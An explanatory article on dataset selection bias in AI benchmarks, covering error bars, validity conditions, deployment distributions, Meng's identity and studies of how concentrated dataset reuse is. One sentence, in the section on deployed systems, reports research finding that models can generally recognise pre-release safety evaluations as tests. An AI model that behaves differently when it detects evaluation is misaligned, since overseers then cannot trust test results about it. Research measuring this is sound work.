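# Dataset selection bias in AI evaluation: how reusing a few benchmarks affects conclusions about deployed systems

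## Benchmarks, scores and what they are used to claim

Dataset selection bias in AI evaluation is the error in a conclusion about an AI system that arises when the datasets used to evaluate it differ systematically from the cases it meets in use. Evaluators mostly get those datasets from benchmarks. A benchmark combines a task, one or more datasets and a scoring rule so that researchers can compare models. Outside research, developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The heads of technology companies quote results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 college-level questions, when they address shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science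 of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

A shareholder wants to know whether the product will sell, and a regulator wants to know whether it will do harm. A score on the benchmark's 14,042 questions is evidence about either only under assumptions about where those questions came from.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, revised 2026) describes a benchmark as having four parts: a task, a standard dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. One of its examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The task is to identify the digit, 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the scoring rule is accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's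 creators, kept the leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999, its entries ranged from 12% error for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best model. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

The data are split because a program could store all 60,000 training images with their labels, repeat each label on request, and still be unable to read a digit it had never seen. Developers therefore fit the model to the training set and count its mistakes on the test set, which is called the holdout method. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be its first use to Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs who received the handwriting of 50 people on punch cards. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, so the test measured performance on new writers rather than on new letters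 from familiar ones.

MNIST's digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose training images were handwritten by two thousand Census Bureau employees and whose test images were handwritten by five hundred high school students. MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them again, so that training and test digits came from the same mix. The test set is therefore a fair sample of that mix, and an MNIST score measures accuracy on scaled and centred digits written by American census staff and teenagers. The US Postal Service had earlier released 9,298 digit images, which Hardt and Recht describe as a fair bit harder to classify. People can read essentially every MNIST digit, but they find a noticeable fraction of the postal ones illegible.

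Developers train language models on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators often cannot know what was in a model's training data. Language models have also changed scoring, because a free-text answer has no single correct label to match. Software, often another language model, does the grading in the automated evaluations that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers.

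### A score as an estimate

Suppose a test set has $n$ items, each a question $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be a scoring rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error of a model $f$ is its average over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is simply the fraction of items the model got wrong. The expected error is the average the model would have over the whole distribution from which the test items came:

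$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

The empirical error estimates the unobserved expected error, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the views of the electorate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same reasoning to language models by treating test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Under standard sampling theory, the standard error for $n$ right-or-wrong questions with observed accuracy $\bar{s}$ is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of $\bar{s}$.

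A model that answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly has an accuracy of 90% and an empirical error of 10%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.0095, so the 95% confidence interval is 90% plus or minus about 1.9 points. If someone repeatedly drew 1,000 fresh items from the same source and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's expected accuracy.

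The margin of error on a benchmark score applies only to accuracy on items from the same source. Four times as many items would halve the interval, and a score of 90% on a test as large as MMLU would have a margin of about half a point. But the formula has no term for items from any other source, so a score with a tiny margin of error can still be badly wrong about the cases a user cares about.

Two corrections make the confidence interval more accurate, though it still applies only to the benchmark. The first allows for questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage tends to miss them all. Miller found that this correction raised the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 0.44 to 1.34. The second is to replace the usual formula on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the formula gives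 unreliable intervals on tests with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", which include the smaller, specialised benchmarks that have become common.

Evaluators can also disagree about what they are estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed set but not across the wider universe. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those already in the benchmark.

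### Three inferences from a score

People who cite a benchmark score usually want to claim more than the score itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions, which they call validity conditions. They draw on the theory of psychological testing, where IQ scores have long raised the same difficulty. They distinguish generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization, and apply them to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Its task is to assign photographs to 1,000 classes.

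Generalizing from a benchmark means using a model's error on the test items to estimate its error on new items from the same source. The estimate is valid if the test data are independent of the model and contain enough items, drawn independently from one distribution. Test data are no longer independent of the model if they are contaminated, meaning that test items or their answers appear in the training data. Adaptive overfitting can also remove this independence, when developers tune models against one test set so often that the models fit its quirks. An evaluation programme that NIST launched in July 2026 keeps its test data from developers to prevent contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

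ImageNet does fairly well here. It has roughly 100 test images per class, enough for stable estimates, although years of reuse raise some doubt about independence. No one can check directly that the images are independent draws from one distribution, and the condition mostly helps specify what that distribution is. ImageNet's photographs came from web searches. At least ten crowd workers looked at each one, and those they disagreed on were dropped. The "same source" is therefore web photographs whose content the workers could agree on, a narrower category than photographs in general.

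Extrapolation uses a model's expected error on one benchmark to predict its error on other datasets and related problems. This works only if performance is stable across the relevant alternatives and scores under one scoring rule are informative about scores under others. Which alternatives are relevant depends on how broad the claim is. The evidence has to come from testing models on those alternatives, not from enlarging the original test. For ImageNet, the evidence is mixed, because absolute scores drop sharply on other image sets but the models' ranking stays largely the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that rankings extrapolate, not absolute scores.

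Conceptualization is the step from benchmark scores to a claim about a broad ability such as "image classification". To support that claim, the task has to describe the ability, the data have to represent its range, and the scoring rule has to reflect what success at it would mean. Psychologists discuss much of this as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. More data help less here, because part of the question is what a term like "image classification" means.

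ImageNet's classes and labels have obvious weaknesses. Hardt and Recht count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Each photograph has one label, though by one estimate about a fifth have several plausible ones. To compensate, the organisers let a model make five guesses and counted it right if any matched. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model shown a miniature schnauzer therefore gets full marks for naming the breed, even if its other guesses include "tiger" and "shovel". A model gets nothing for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

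Each broader claim must also meet the conditions of the narrower ones. If generalization fails, it can't support a conclusion about ability, even if the classes were well chosen. A decision to deploy has further requirements, none of which a valid interpretation of the score guarantees. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that the rule for turning scores into action reflect the real costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system.

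### Two levels of sampling

The gap between generalization and extrapolation can be described statistically using two kinds of sampling. Item sampling is drawing items from a source to make a dataset. Dataset sampling is choosing a few datasets to represent all the situations that matter. Ordinary error bars measure only the uncertainty from item sampling.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks for AI coding agents, explains its error bars unusually clearly. The interval on its leaderboard estimates how far a score would move on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks", and a separate figure covers how much results vary when an agent repeats the same task. How widely the interval applies depends on what counts as "equally reasonable". Another hundred tasks by similar experts would qualify, but a particular company's backlog might look quite different.

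*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables containing text, includes a formal model of dataset sampling. It treats a benchmark as $N$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of datasets. Model $i$ has an average performance $\mu_i$ over $\mathcal{D}$, and its score on any one dataset differs from $\mu_i$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of its average score is then $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Since $N$ is the number of datasets, adding more items to each dataset does not increase $N$.

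Suppose a model scores 95, 92, 90, 78 and 70% on five datasets of 1,000 items each. The average is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 1 point either way based on item sampling, but that interval applies only to those five datasets. To estimate the average over all such datasets, we need to account for the spread between scores, which have a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 4.7, and with so few datasets the correct multiplier is 2.78 rather than 1.96, so the interval widens to about 13 points either way. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes performance as usually highly variable across datasets and recommends that researchers settle their criteria for including datasets before they run a comparison.

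Even the 13-point figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the five datasets were drawn at random. Evaluators more often choose datasets that are easy to get, which is called a convenience sample. If models do better on those datasets than on others, the average is too high, and adding more datasets chosen the same way will not correct it.

### Deployed systems and the cases they meet

People usually want to know about a deployed system, which includes not only the model but also the operator's prompts, the tools the model can call, the people who use it and the setting in which they use it. Any of these can change performance while the model stays the same. When OpenAI compared public chats with its own production traffic, it ran both through the same full set of components so that the results would reflect "deployed-system behavior rather than the model in isolation".

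The deployment distribution is the mix of cases that such a system meets in actual use, with the share of each kind. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the cases and the system gets a fraction $a_k$ of them right, its accuracy in use is

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

A hypothetical customer-service assistant is right on 95% of billing questions, 80% of technical faults and 60% of messages in customers' second languages. If these make up 70%, 20% and 10% of its messages, it is right 88.5% of the time. If the company expands abroad and the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, accuracy falls to 80%, even though neither the model nor its accuracy on each kind of case has changed. A test set also has a particular mix of cases, which its makers set deliberately or by accident.

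Real deployment distributions are more complex than a mix of three kinds of message. *RealClawBench* (2026), which draws on logs of developers working with AI agents, describes its distribution as a mix of files, commands, tools, workspace state and user intents. It reduced 450,766 raw calls to the system to 281 test items. It fixed the distribution to preserve before filtering for quality, because the filter would otherwise have changed that distribution unnoticed.

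In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) judge that most safety evaluations run before a model's release give limited evidence of how often it will misbehave in use. They find that the chosen test cases are unrepresentative and cover too little of the deployment distribution, and that models can generally recognise the evaluations as tests.

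## What dataset selection bias is and how it differs from other faults

Evaluators rarely know a deployment distribution exactly, but supposing that they do makes it possible to write down how far a benchmark score misses performance in use. Divide the cases a system might meet into settings, such as short exam questions or long documents. Let $s_i$ be a model's true score in setting $i$, $p_i$ the share of actual use that falls in that setting, and $w_i$ the weight that the evaluation gives it, which is zero if nobody tests it. The evaluation score is then $\sum_i w_i s_i$ and the score in use is $\sum_i p_i s_i$. Dataset selection bias is the difference:

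$$\text{bias} = \sum_i (w_i - p_i)\, s_i$$

The weights and the shares of use each add up to 1, so the differences $w_i - p_i$ add up to zero, and an evaluation that overweights some settings must underweight others. If a model scores the same in every setting, its overall score is therefore unbiased, however far the weights are from the shares of use. The differences bias the score only when they are correlated with the model's performance. The score is too high if the evaluation overweights settings where the model does well, and too low if it overweights settings where the model does badly.

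Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call a closely related error evaluation bias. Their term also covers unsuitable scoring rules, which dataset selection bias does not. They distinguish it from representation bias, in which part of the population is underrepresented in the training data. Their example is commercial face-analysis software that performed much worse on darker-skinned women. The failures were probably caused by too little training data, but benchmarks did not expose them because darker-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common benchmarks. A program that misclassified all of those IJB-A images could still have scored 95.6%.

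### Two models in four settings

Suppose a company is choosing between two models. It relies on an evaluation made up mostly of short exam questions in English, with some long documents. But its users will also write in other languages and ask about recent events.

| Setting | Weight in the evaluation | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English exam questions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 92 | 86 |
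| Long documents | 0.2 | 0.3 | 70 | 78 |
| Other languages | 0 | 0.3 | 60 | 72 |
| Recent events | 0 | 0.2 | 65 | 68 |
| **Evaluation score** | | | **87.6** | **84.4** |
| **Score in use** | | | **70.4** | **75.8** |

Model A's evaluation score is $0.8 \times 92 + 0.2 \times 70 = 87.6$, which is 3.2 points higher than B's, but in use A scores 5.4 points lower than B. The evaluation overstates A's performance by 17.2 points and B's by only 8.6, because A's scores drop more outside exam questions. The same datasets can produce a different bias for each model, so the company can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

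Suppose B trailed A by 6 points everywhere, scoring 86, 64, 54 and 59. Its evaluation score would be 81.6 and its score in use 64.4. Both models' scores would be 17.2 points too high, but A would lead by 6 points either way. The bias in the gap between two models is $\sum_i (w_i - p_i)(s_i^A - s_i^B)$, which is zero when the gap is constant because the weight differences add up to zero.

If model A does better than model B in every setting, even by varying amounts, it ranks higher however the settings are weighted, although the evaluation may get the size of its lead wrong. The ranking can reverse only if B does better in at least one setting. This sometimes happens with real models, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing only the mix of items could change which of two models came out ahead.

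### Meng's identity

Survey statisticians have dealt with the same problem for much longer. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) considered which is more trustworthy, a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a nonrandom dataset that covers 80% of the population. To answer this, Meng derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average. The expression also applies to benchmarks if settings replace people and scores replace their answers.

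Suppose that use spreads evenly over $N$ settings and that the evaluation includes $n$ of them with equal weight. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the evaluation includes setting $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f = n/N$ be the fraction included. The error is the average score over the included settings minus the average $\bar{s}$ over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i s_i - \bar{s} = \frac{1}{f}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i s_i - f\bar{s}\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, s)}{f}$$

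The expression in brackets is the covariance of inclusion and score, since the average of $R_i$ is $f$. A covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ multiplied by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 a fraction $f$ of the time and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting this and dividing by $f$ gives Meng's identity:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_s$$

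Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across all settings. For example, if use were spread evenly over the four settings and the evaluation included only exam questions and long documents, weighted equally, Model A would score 81 against a true average of 71.75, an error of 9.25 points. The identity gives the same error. Half the settings are included, so the square root in the identity is 1. The scores have a standard deviation of about 12.2 points and a correlation with inclusion of about 0.76, and multiplying these gives 9.25 points, apart from rounding.

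The identity is purely algebraic, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out. Under random selection, $\rho$ averages zero over many draws, with a mean square of $1/(N-1)$, though it need not be zero on any given draw. Error bars for dataset sampling measure this chance variation, while dataset selection bias is the part that remains after averaging over many repeats of the same selection process.

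Suppose a model's scores across 100 settings have a standard deviation of 12 points, and an evaluation includes ten of those settings. If the evaluator drew the ten at random, a typical error in the average score would be about 3.6 points. If the evaluator chose them for convenience, and a setting's inclusion had a correlation of 0.3 with the model's score on it, the error would be $0.3 \times 3 \times 12$, or 10.8 points. Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, which is approximately $\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$, where $f$ is the fraction of settings included and $\rho$ is the correlation. Here it is about 1.2, so the ten convenient settings would estimate the average about as well as one setting picked at random.

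Meng applied his identity to the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. The real margin of error would be around 5 percentage points, compared with 0.06 from the usual formula. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) later used the same identity to break down the errors of very large vaccination surveys.

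These examples are less alarming for benchmarks than for elections because benchmarks sample from much smaller populations. A correlation of 0.005 does serious damage in a population of 230 million because the error it causes, measured against the ordinary standard error, grows with the square root of the population size. Among 100 settings, the same correlation would shift the average of ten settings by less than 0.2 points. Only a sizeable correlation would make a benchmark misleading, but one is easy to imagine if evaluators favour data that are clean, public, in English and easy to grade, and models also find such data easier.

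Meng also shows that the correlation can't be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has $R = 1$ and so $R$ doesn't vary. Meng could estimate the correlation for Trump voters only because the votes had since been counted. For a benchmark, the equivalent of the vote count is evidence from settings the benchmark leaves out.

### Why more test items do not reduce it

The identity does not include the number of test items. Adding items to a dataset narrows the margin of error but doesn't change the settings or their weights, so the bias remains. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Model A's evaluation score of 87.6 would have a margin of error of about 2 points with 1,000 items and about 0.2 with 100,000. Its score in use is 70.4, far outside both intervals.

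Covering more settings can reduce the error. If the correlation stayed at 0.3, going from ten of the 100 settings to 50 would cut the error from 10.8 points to 3.6. But if an evaluator chooses new datasets the same way as before, they may come from settings already covered, which would leave $f$ unchanged. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses Meng's identity to make the same point about machine-learning data in general, that more data does not make up for biased sampling.

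In *No Free Delivery Service*, Nickel (2024) distinguishes the sampling distribution, which is what a social system happens to record, from the target distribution, which is the cases someone wants to draw conclusions about. A film recommender, for example, learns from the films people chose to rate but is meant to predict what every user would think of every film. Question-answering data likewise come from facts that people bothered to publish. In both cases, a few popular films or subjects account for much of the record. Nickel proves that, without strong assumptions, testing on held-out data of this kind cannot validate a model for the vast majority of the system. Collecting more of the same data or adding small hand-made benchmarks is not an efficient fix.

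How much this matters for a product depends on the target distribution. Nickel's target gives equal weight to every pair of user and film, or to every possible fact. People who use a product tend to ask about popular things, which are also overrepresented in the data, so its deployment distribution may be closer to the data than Nickel's target is. The proof matters most for claims that are meant to cover rare cases as well.

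### Five premises from score to deployment

Suppose someone reads A's score of 87.6 and concludes that the system will be right about 88% of the time in use. Unrepresentative datasets are only one of the ways this could go wrong. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The test items are independent of the model.
2. The labels are sound, and the items are a fair sample of the source from which each dataset came.
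3. The chosen datasets stand for the cases of use.
4. The task and the scoring rule capture what matters in use.
5. The tested configuration is the deployed one.

Dataset selection bias occurs when the chosen datasets do not represent the cases a system meets in use. It differs from contamination and adaptive overfitting, which make the test data no longer independent of the system, and from label error, which makes some of the reference answers wrong. It also differs from poor construct validity, where the task or the scoring rule misses what matters. If the operator has changed the configuration, the score may belong to a different system. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) combine representativeness and construct validity in *Data and its (dis)contents*, where they write that a task that maps directly onto a use makes a suitable benchmark if it is well aligned with that use and the dataset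 is sufficiently representative of what systems would meet in production.

A little algebra shows where each fault enters. Let $\hat{s}_i$ be the measured score in a setting, $s_i$ the tested model's true score on that task, and $u_i$ the deployed system's success at what actually matters there. Then

$$\sum_i w_i \hat{s}_i - \sum_i p_i u_i = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i(\hat{s}_i - s_i)}_{\text{mismeasured scores}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (w_i - p_i)s_i}_{\text{dataset selection bias}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i(s_i - u_i)}_{\text{wrong quantity or wrong system}}$$

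Contamination, adaptive overfitting, label error and sampling noise make the measured scores wrong. Dataset selection bias would remain even if every measured score were accurate. The two kinds of error can also cancel by luck, as when wrong labels lower a score that easy datasets have raised. The sum on the right makes sense only if $s_i$ and $u_i$ are on the same scale, and often they are not. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of legal work, where a change of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy is not equivalent to a change of 0.10 in the probability of a defective draft.

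#### Contamination and adaptive overfitting

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change between runs, and it passes every check of internal consistency. But the top-ranked models are those that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures how well they memorised the site's solutions.

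Adaptive overfitting can occur without any leak of test data, because it only requires that developers see each model's test score before they design the next one, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) defines the resulting error as the gap between a model's accuracy on the test set and its accuracy on the distribution the test set was drawn from. Dataset selection bias is the further gap between that distribution and the cases the deployed system handles.

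Another difference is that a larger test set reduces the risk of overfitting to it but doesn't reduce dataset selection bias. If developers fixed 1,000 models in advance and tested them all on 10,000 independent items, standard bounds give at least a 95% chance that every model's measured accuracy would be within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy on the source of those items. The guarantee is weaker when developers adjust models using earlier results on the same test, but a larger test set still strengthens it.

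#### Label error

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. Experts can find such errors by checking the items, without knowing where people will use the model. The same check may not reveal dataset selection bias, because each item may be a good question.

One faulty procedure can cause both labelling errors and selection bias. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, describe sarcasm datasets built from posts that users had tagged "#sarcasm". People use the tag inconsistently, so some labels are wrong. The method also misses untagged sarcastic remarks, which may be a different sort of sarcasm, and there is no way to estimate how many it misses.

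#### Construct validity

Researchers don't agree on where dataset selection bias ends and poor construct validity begins. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats unrepresentative data as part of the wider question of what a benchmark measures, and compares it to an instrument calibrated to the wrong distribution. Gevers and colleagues count a narrow range of languages and subjects as a problem of external validity (how well a result holds beyond the data it came from), but discuss over-reliance on multiple-choice questions under construct validity. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for a coding benchmark that tests only function completion, not debugging or code review, and says that such gaps often come from convenience sampling.

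An evaluator can distinguish dataset selection bias from other faults by keeping the task and the scoring rule but swapping in cases from actual use. For example, a law firm could replace a benchmark's multiple-choice exam questions with multiple-choice questions about its own clients' problems. If the score now predicts how useful the model is to the firm's lawyers, the fault was dataset selection. If it still doesn't, perhaps because lawyers have to find the relevant law and write a memo, the firm needs a different task.

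This works only when the claim is about a particular use. Someone who claims that a model has "reasoning ability" in general has not specified a deployment distribution, so there are no shares $p_i$ to put into the formula. Whether the benchmark covers enough kinds of reasoning then depends on what "reasoning ability" means, which is a question of construct validity.

#### A changed configuration

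Reynolds points out that a base model, the same model connected to a database, a complete application that checks citations, and a memo that a lawyer has reviewed are four different things to test. A result for one does not necessarily hold for another, even if they share a product name. Smaller changes, such as paraphrasing the instructions in a prompt, also matter. Of 212 papers in a survey that Gevers and colleagues cite, only 20.7% sufficiently controlled for differences in prompts, settings and other parts of the evaluation procedure.

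The same paper notes that Meta's Llama 4 team submitted 27 private variants to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. This made it harder to distinguish the version the public could use from the one that did best on the site. It also weakened the assumption of independence, because the best of 27 variants leads partly by luck.

### Hard cases

Suppose an evaluator suspects that models have memorised an old set of exam questions, so they write new questions of the same kind and keep them secret. The new questions are independent of the models' training data, but they still lack the long documents, languages and recent events missing from the old set, so any dataset selection bias remains. NIST's programme of testing on secret data has the same limit. Researchers and domain experts may contribute the datasets, according to PYMNTS, but keeping the datasets secret can't ensure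 that they represent any particular use.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new test set. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets had been collected, rather than to adaptive overfitting. Overfitting should have made gains on the old set carry over less and less to the new one, but each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with more than a point on the new one. On another version of the new set, the drop was only 3%. Paullada and colleagues trace much of the difference to how far annotators had to agree before an image was kept. Even a replica "from the same source" can therefore differ enough to change absolute scores by several points.

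These experiments are also the best evidence that adaptive overfitting is a smaller problem than many had feared. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by them and by similar results from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. These findings don't settle whether the same is true of language models, which can pick up whole test questions and answers from the web.

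A leaked but representative test set has the opposite fault. Suppose a company tests a model on a random sample of last year's customer messages, some of which were in the model's training data with their answers. The weights match the shares of use, so there is no dataset selection bias. If the model would get 75% of unseen messages right but has memorised the answers to 40% of the sample, it scores 85%. Contamination causes the whole ten-point error, and a new sample of messages from the same customers would remove it. The error would be smaller if customers often repeated last year's questions, because the model could then use its memorised answers in deployment too.

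Some evaluators choose hard items on purpose. Suppose 90% of the cases in use are routine and a model gets 98% of them right, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 60% of those right. Its accuracy in use is 94.2%, but it scores 60% on a test made up only of hard cases. That score correctly measures how the model handles hard cases, but it understates accuracy in use by more than 34 points. Whether a dataset is biased therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

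How a benchmark's builders choose hard cases can make a comparison between models unfair, even if the comparison is only about how the models handle hard cases. Some benchmarks grow by adding questions that current models get wrong, and Gevers and colleagues warn that such questions may reflect the failures of a particular model at a particular time. A test built from one model's mistakes is harder for that model than for a rival with different weaknesses. In Meng's terms, the correlation between a question's inclusion and the model's score on it is strongly negative for the first model and closer to zero for the rival.

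If fifty papers all find method A better than method B on the same three datasets, their agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from one team's bug or a lucky run. But it provides no further evidence about other settings, because the datasets differ from the cases of use in the same ways in every paper. Reynolds similarly points out that comparisons among related models on shared benchmarks are not independent replications.

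If A's advantage varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over three datasets drawn at random would have a standard error of 5.8 points. Counting the fifty papers' results as 150 separate datasets would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too small because there are still only three datasets. In a 2006 passage that Suresh and Guttag quote, the statistician David Hand warned of another problem with heavy reuse, which is that overfitting to a collection of datasets becomes more serious the more people use it to compare methods.

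## How few datasets are used, and why

Researchers run much of their testing on a few popular datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to count dataset use across the whole of machine learning, for the years 2015 to 2020. Its data came from Papers With Code, an online catalogue that researchers at Facebook created and volunteers helped to fill. In June 2021 the catalogue listed 4,384 datasets. It groups papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and the study covered the 133 broad tasks with more than 34 papers each.

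### Concentration from 2015 to 2020

For each task, they measured how unevenly papers used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If papers on a task use $n$ datasets, and they use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the coefficient (with a correction for small samples) is

$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{x}} \times \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|$$

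The Gini coefficient is the average difference in usage between two datasets, divided by twice the average usage $\bar{x}$. Suppose papers on one task use five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. The average difference between two datasets is 24 and the average usage is 20, so the Gini coefficient is 24/40, or 0.60. It would be 0 if papers used all five equally, and 1 if every paper used the same one.

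By 2020, the median task had a Gini coefficient for dataset use of 0.60. Koch and colleagues compare this with World Bank figures for income, which are about 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country. Using a statistical model that accounts for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020. The trend was weaker in language tasks, where whether concentration rose at all depended on the details of the model.

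A Gini coefficient doesn't measure how many datasets a field uses. If all the papers were split equally between two datasets, the coefficient would be 0, even though two is very few. It can also rise when new datasets appear and few papers use them. Adding five datasets to the example above, each used once, would raise the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.76, even though the leading dataset's share would fall slightly. So the increase that Koch and colleagues found doesn't necessarily mean that the most popular datasets gained a larger share of use, and could be partly due to new datasets that were rarely used.

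Their figures on borrowed datasets support the same conclusion. In the median task community, 57.8% of dataset use involved data built for a different task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language. Image generation is an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers used datasets designed for generating images. Yet the task communities did create datasets of their own, which made up 62.5% of the distinct datasets in the median community.

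Borrowing isn't always a mistake, since some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to suit the new task. The catalogue doesn't separate these cases from those where researchers reuse the dataset unchanged. But a borrowed dataset reflects choices its makers made for another purpose, and relabelling can't undo all of them.

Usage was even more concentrated by institution than by dataset. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 usages, with each dataset assigned to the institution of its last-named author. A paper that used three datasets counts as three usages, so this doesn't mean that half of all papers relied on those institutions. Under looser rules for what counts as a usage, nine institutions accounted for more than half, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft.

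The catalogue contained 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, although those papers received 89.3% of the citations. Coverage was much better for 2020 than for 2015, so the trend is less certain than the level. Software found many of the usages by searching papers for dataset names, so some may be only mentions, and others may be training rather than testing. The count also stops two years before ChatGPT, so it gives a baseline for the field before chatbots but can't show how people evaluate them.

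### New benchmarks made from old data

A newer review covers language models, but it examines how researchers build benchmarks rather than which ones they use. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of six leading conferences. They found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reuse data from existing benchmarks, and that 7.7% take their items from another benchmark alone. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks used only convenience samples, and those of a further 27.0% combined them with other methods. Nearly two in five benchmarks therefore contain at least some data chosen because it was easy to get.

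These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also ends with papers from 2024 and counts each benchmark once, regardless of how many people use it.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how convenience can distort a test. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The individual questions are sound, but a model's score on a benchmark that reuses them may not predict how well the model handles harder arithmetic.

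MMLU, a multiple-choice test that company heads quote to shareholders, shows how old questions can stay in use under new names. Its creators gathered questions from free online material such as practice exams. As the best models neared the maximum score, other researchers made MMLU-Pro, which keeps many of the original questions, offers up to ten answers instead of four and adds harder questions from other sources. MMMLU and MMLU-Indic are translations of MMLU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in a single row in its list of benchmarks that developers report.

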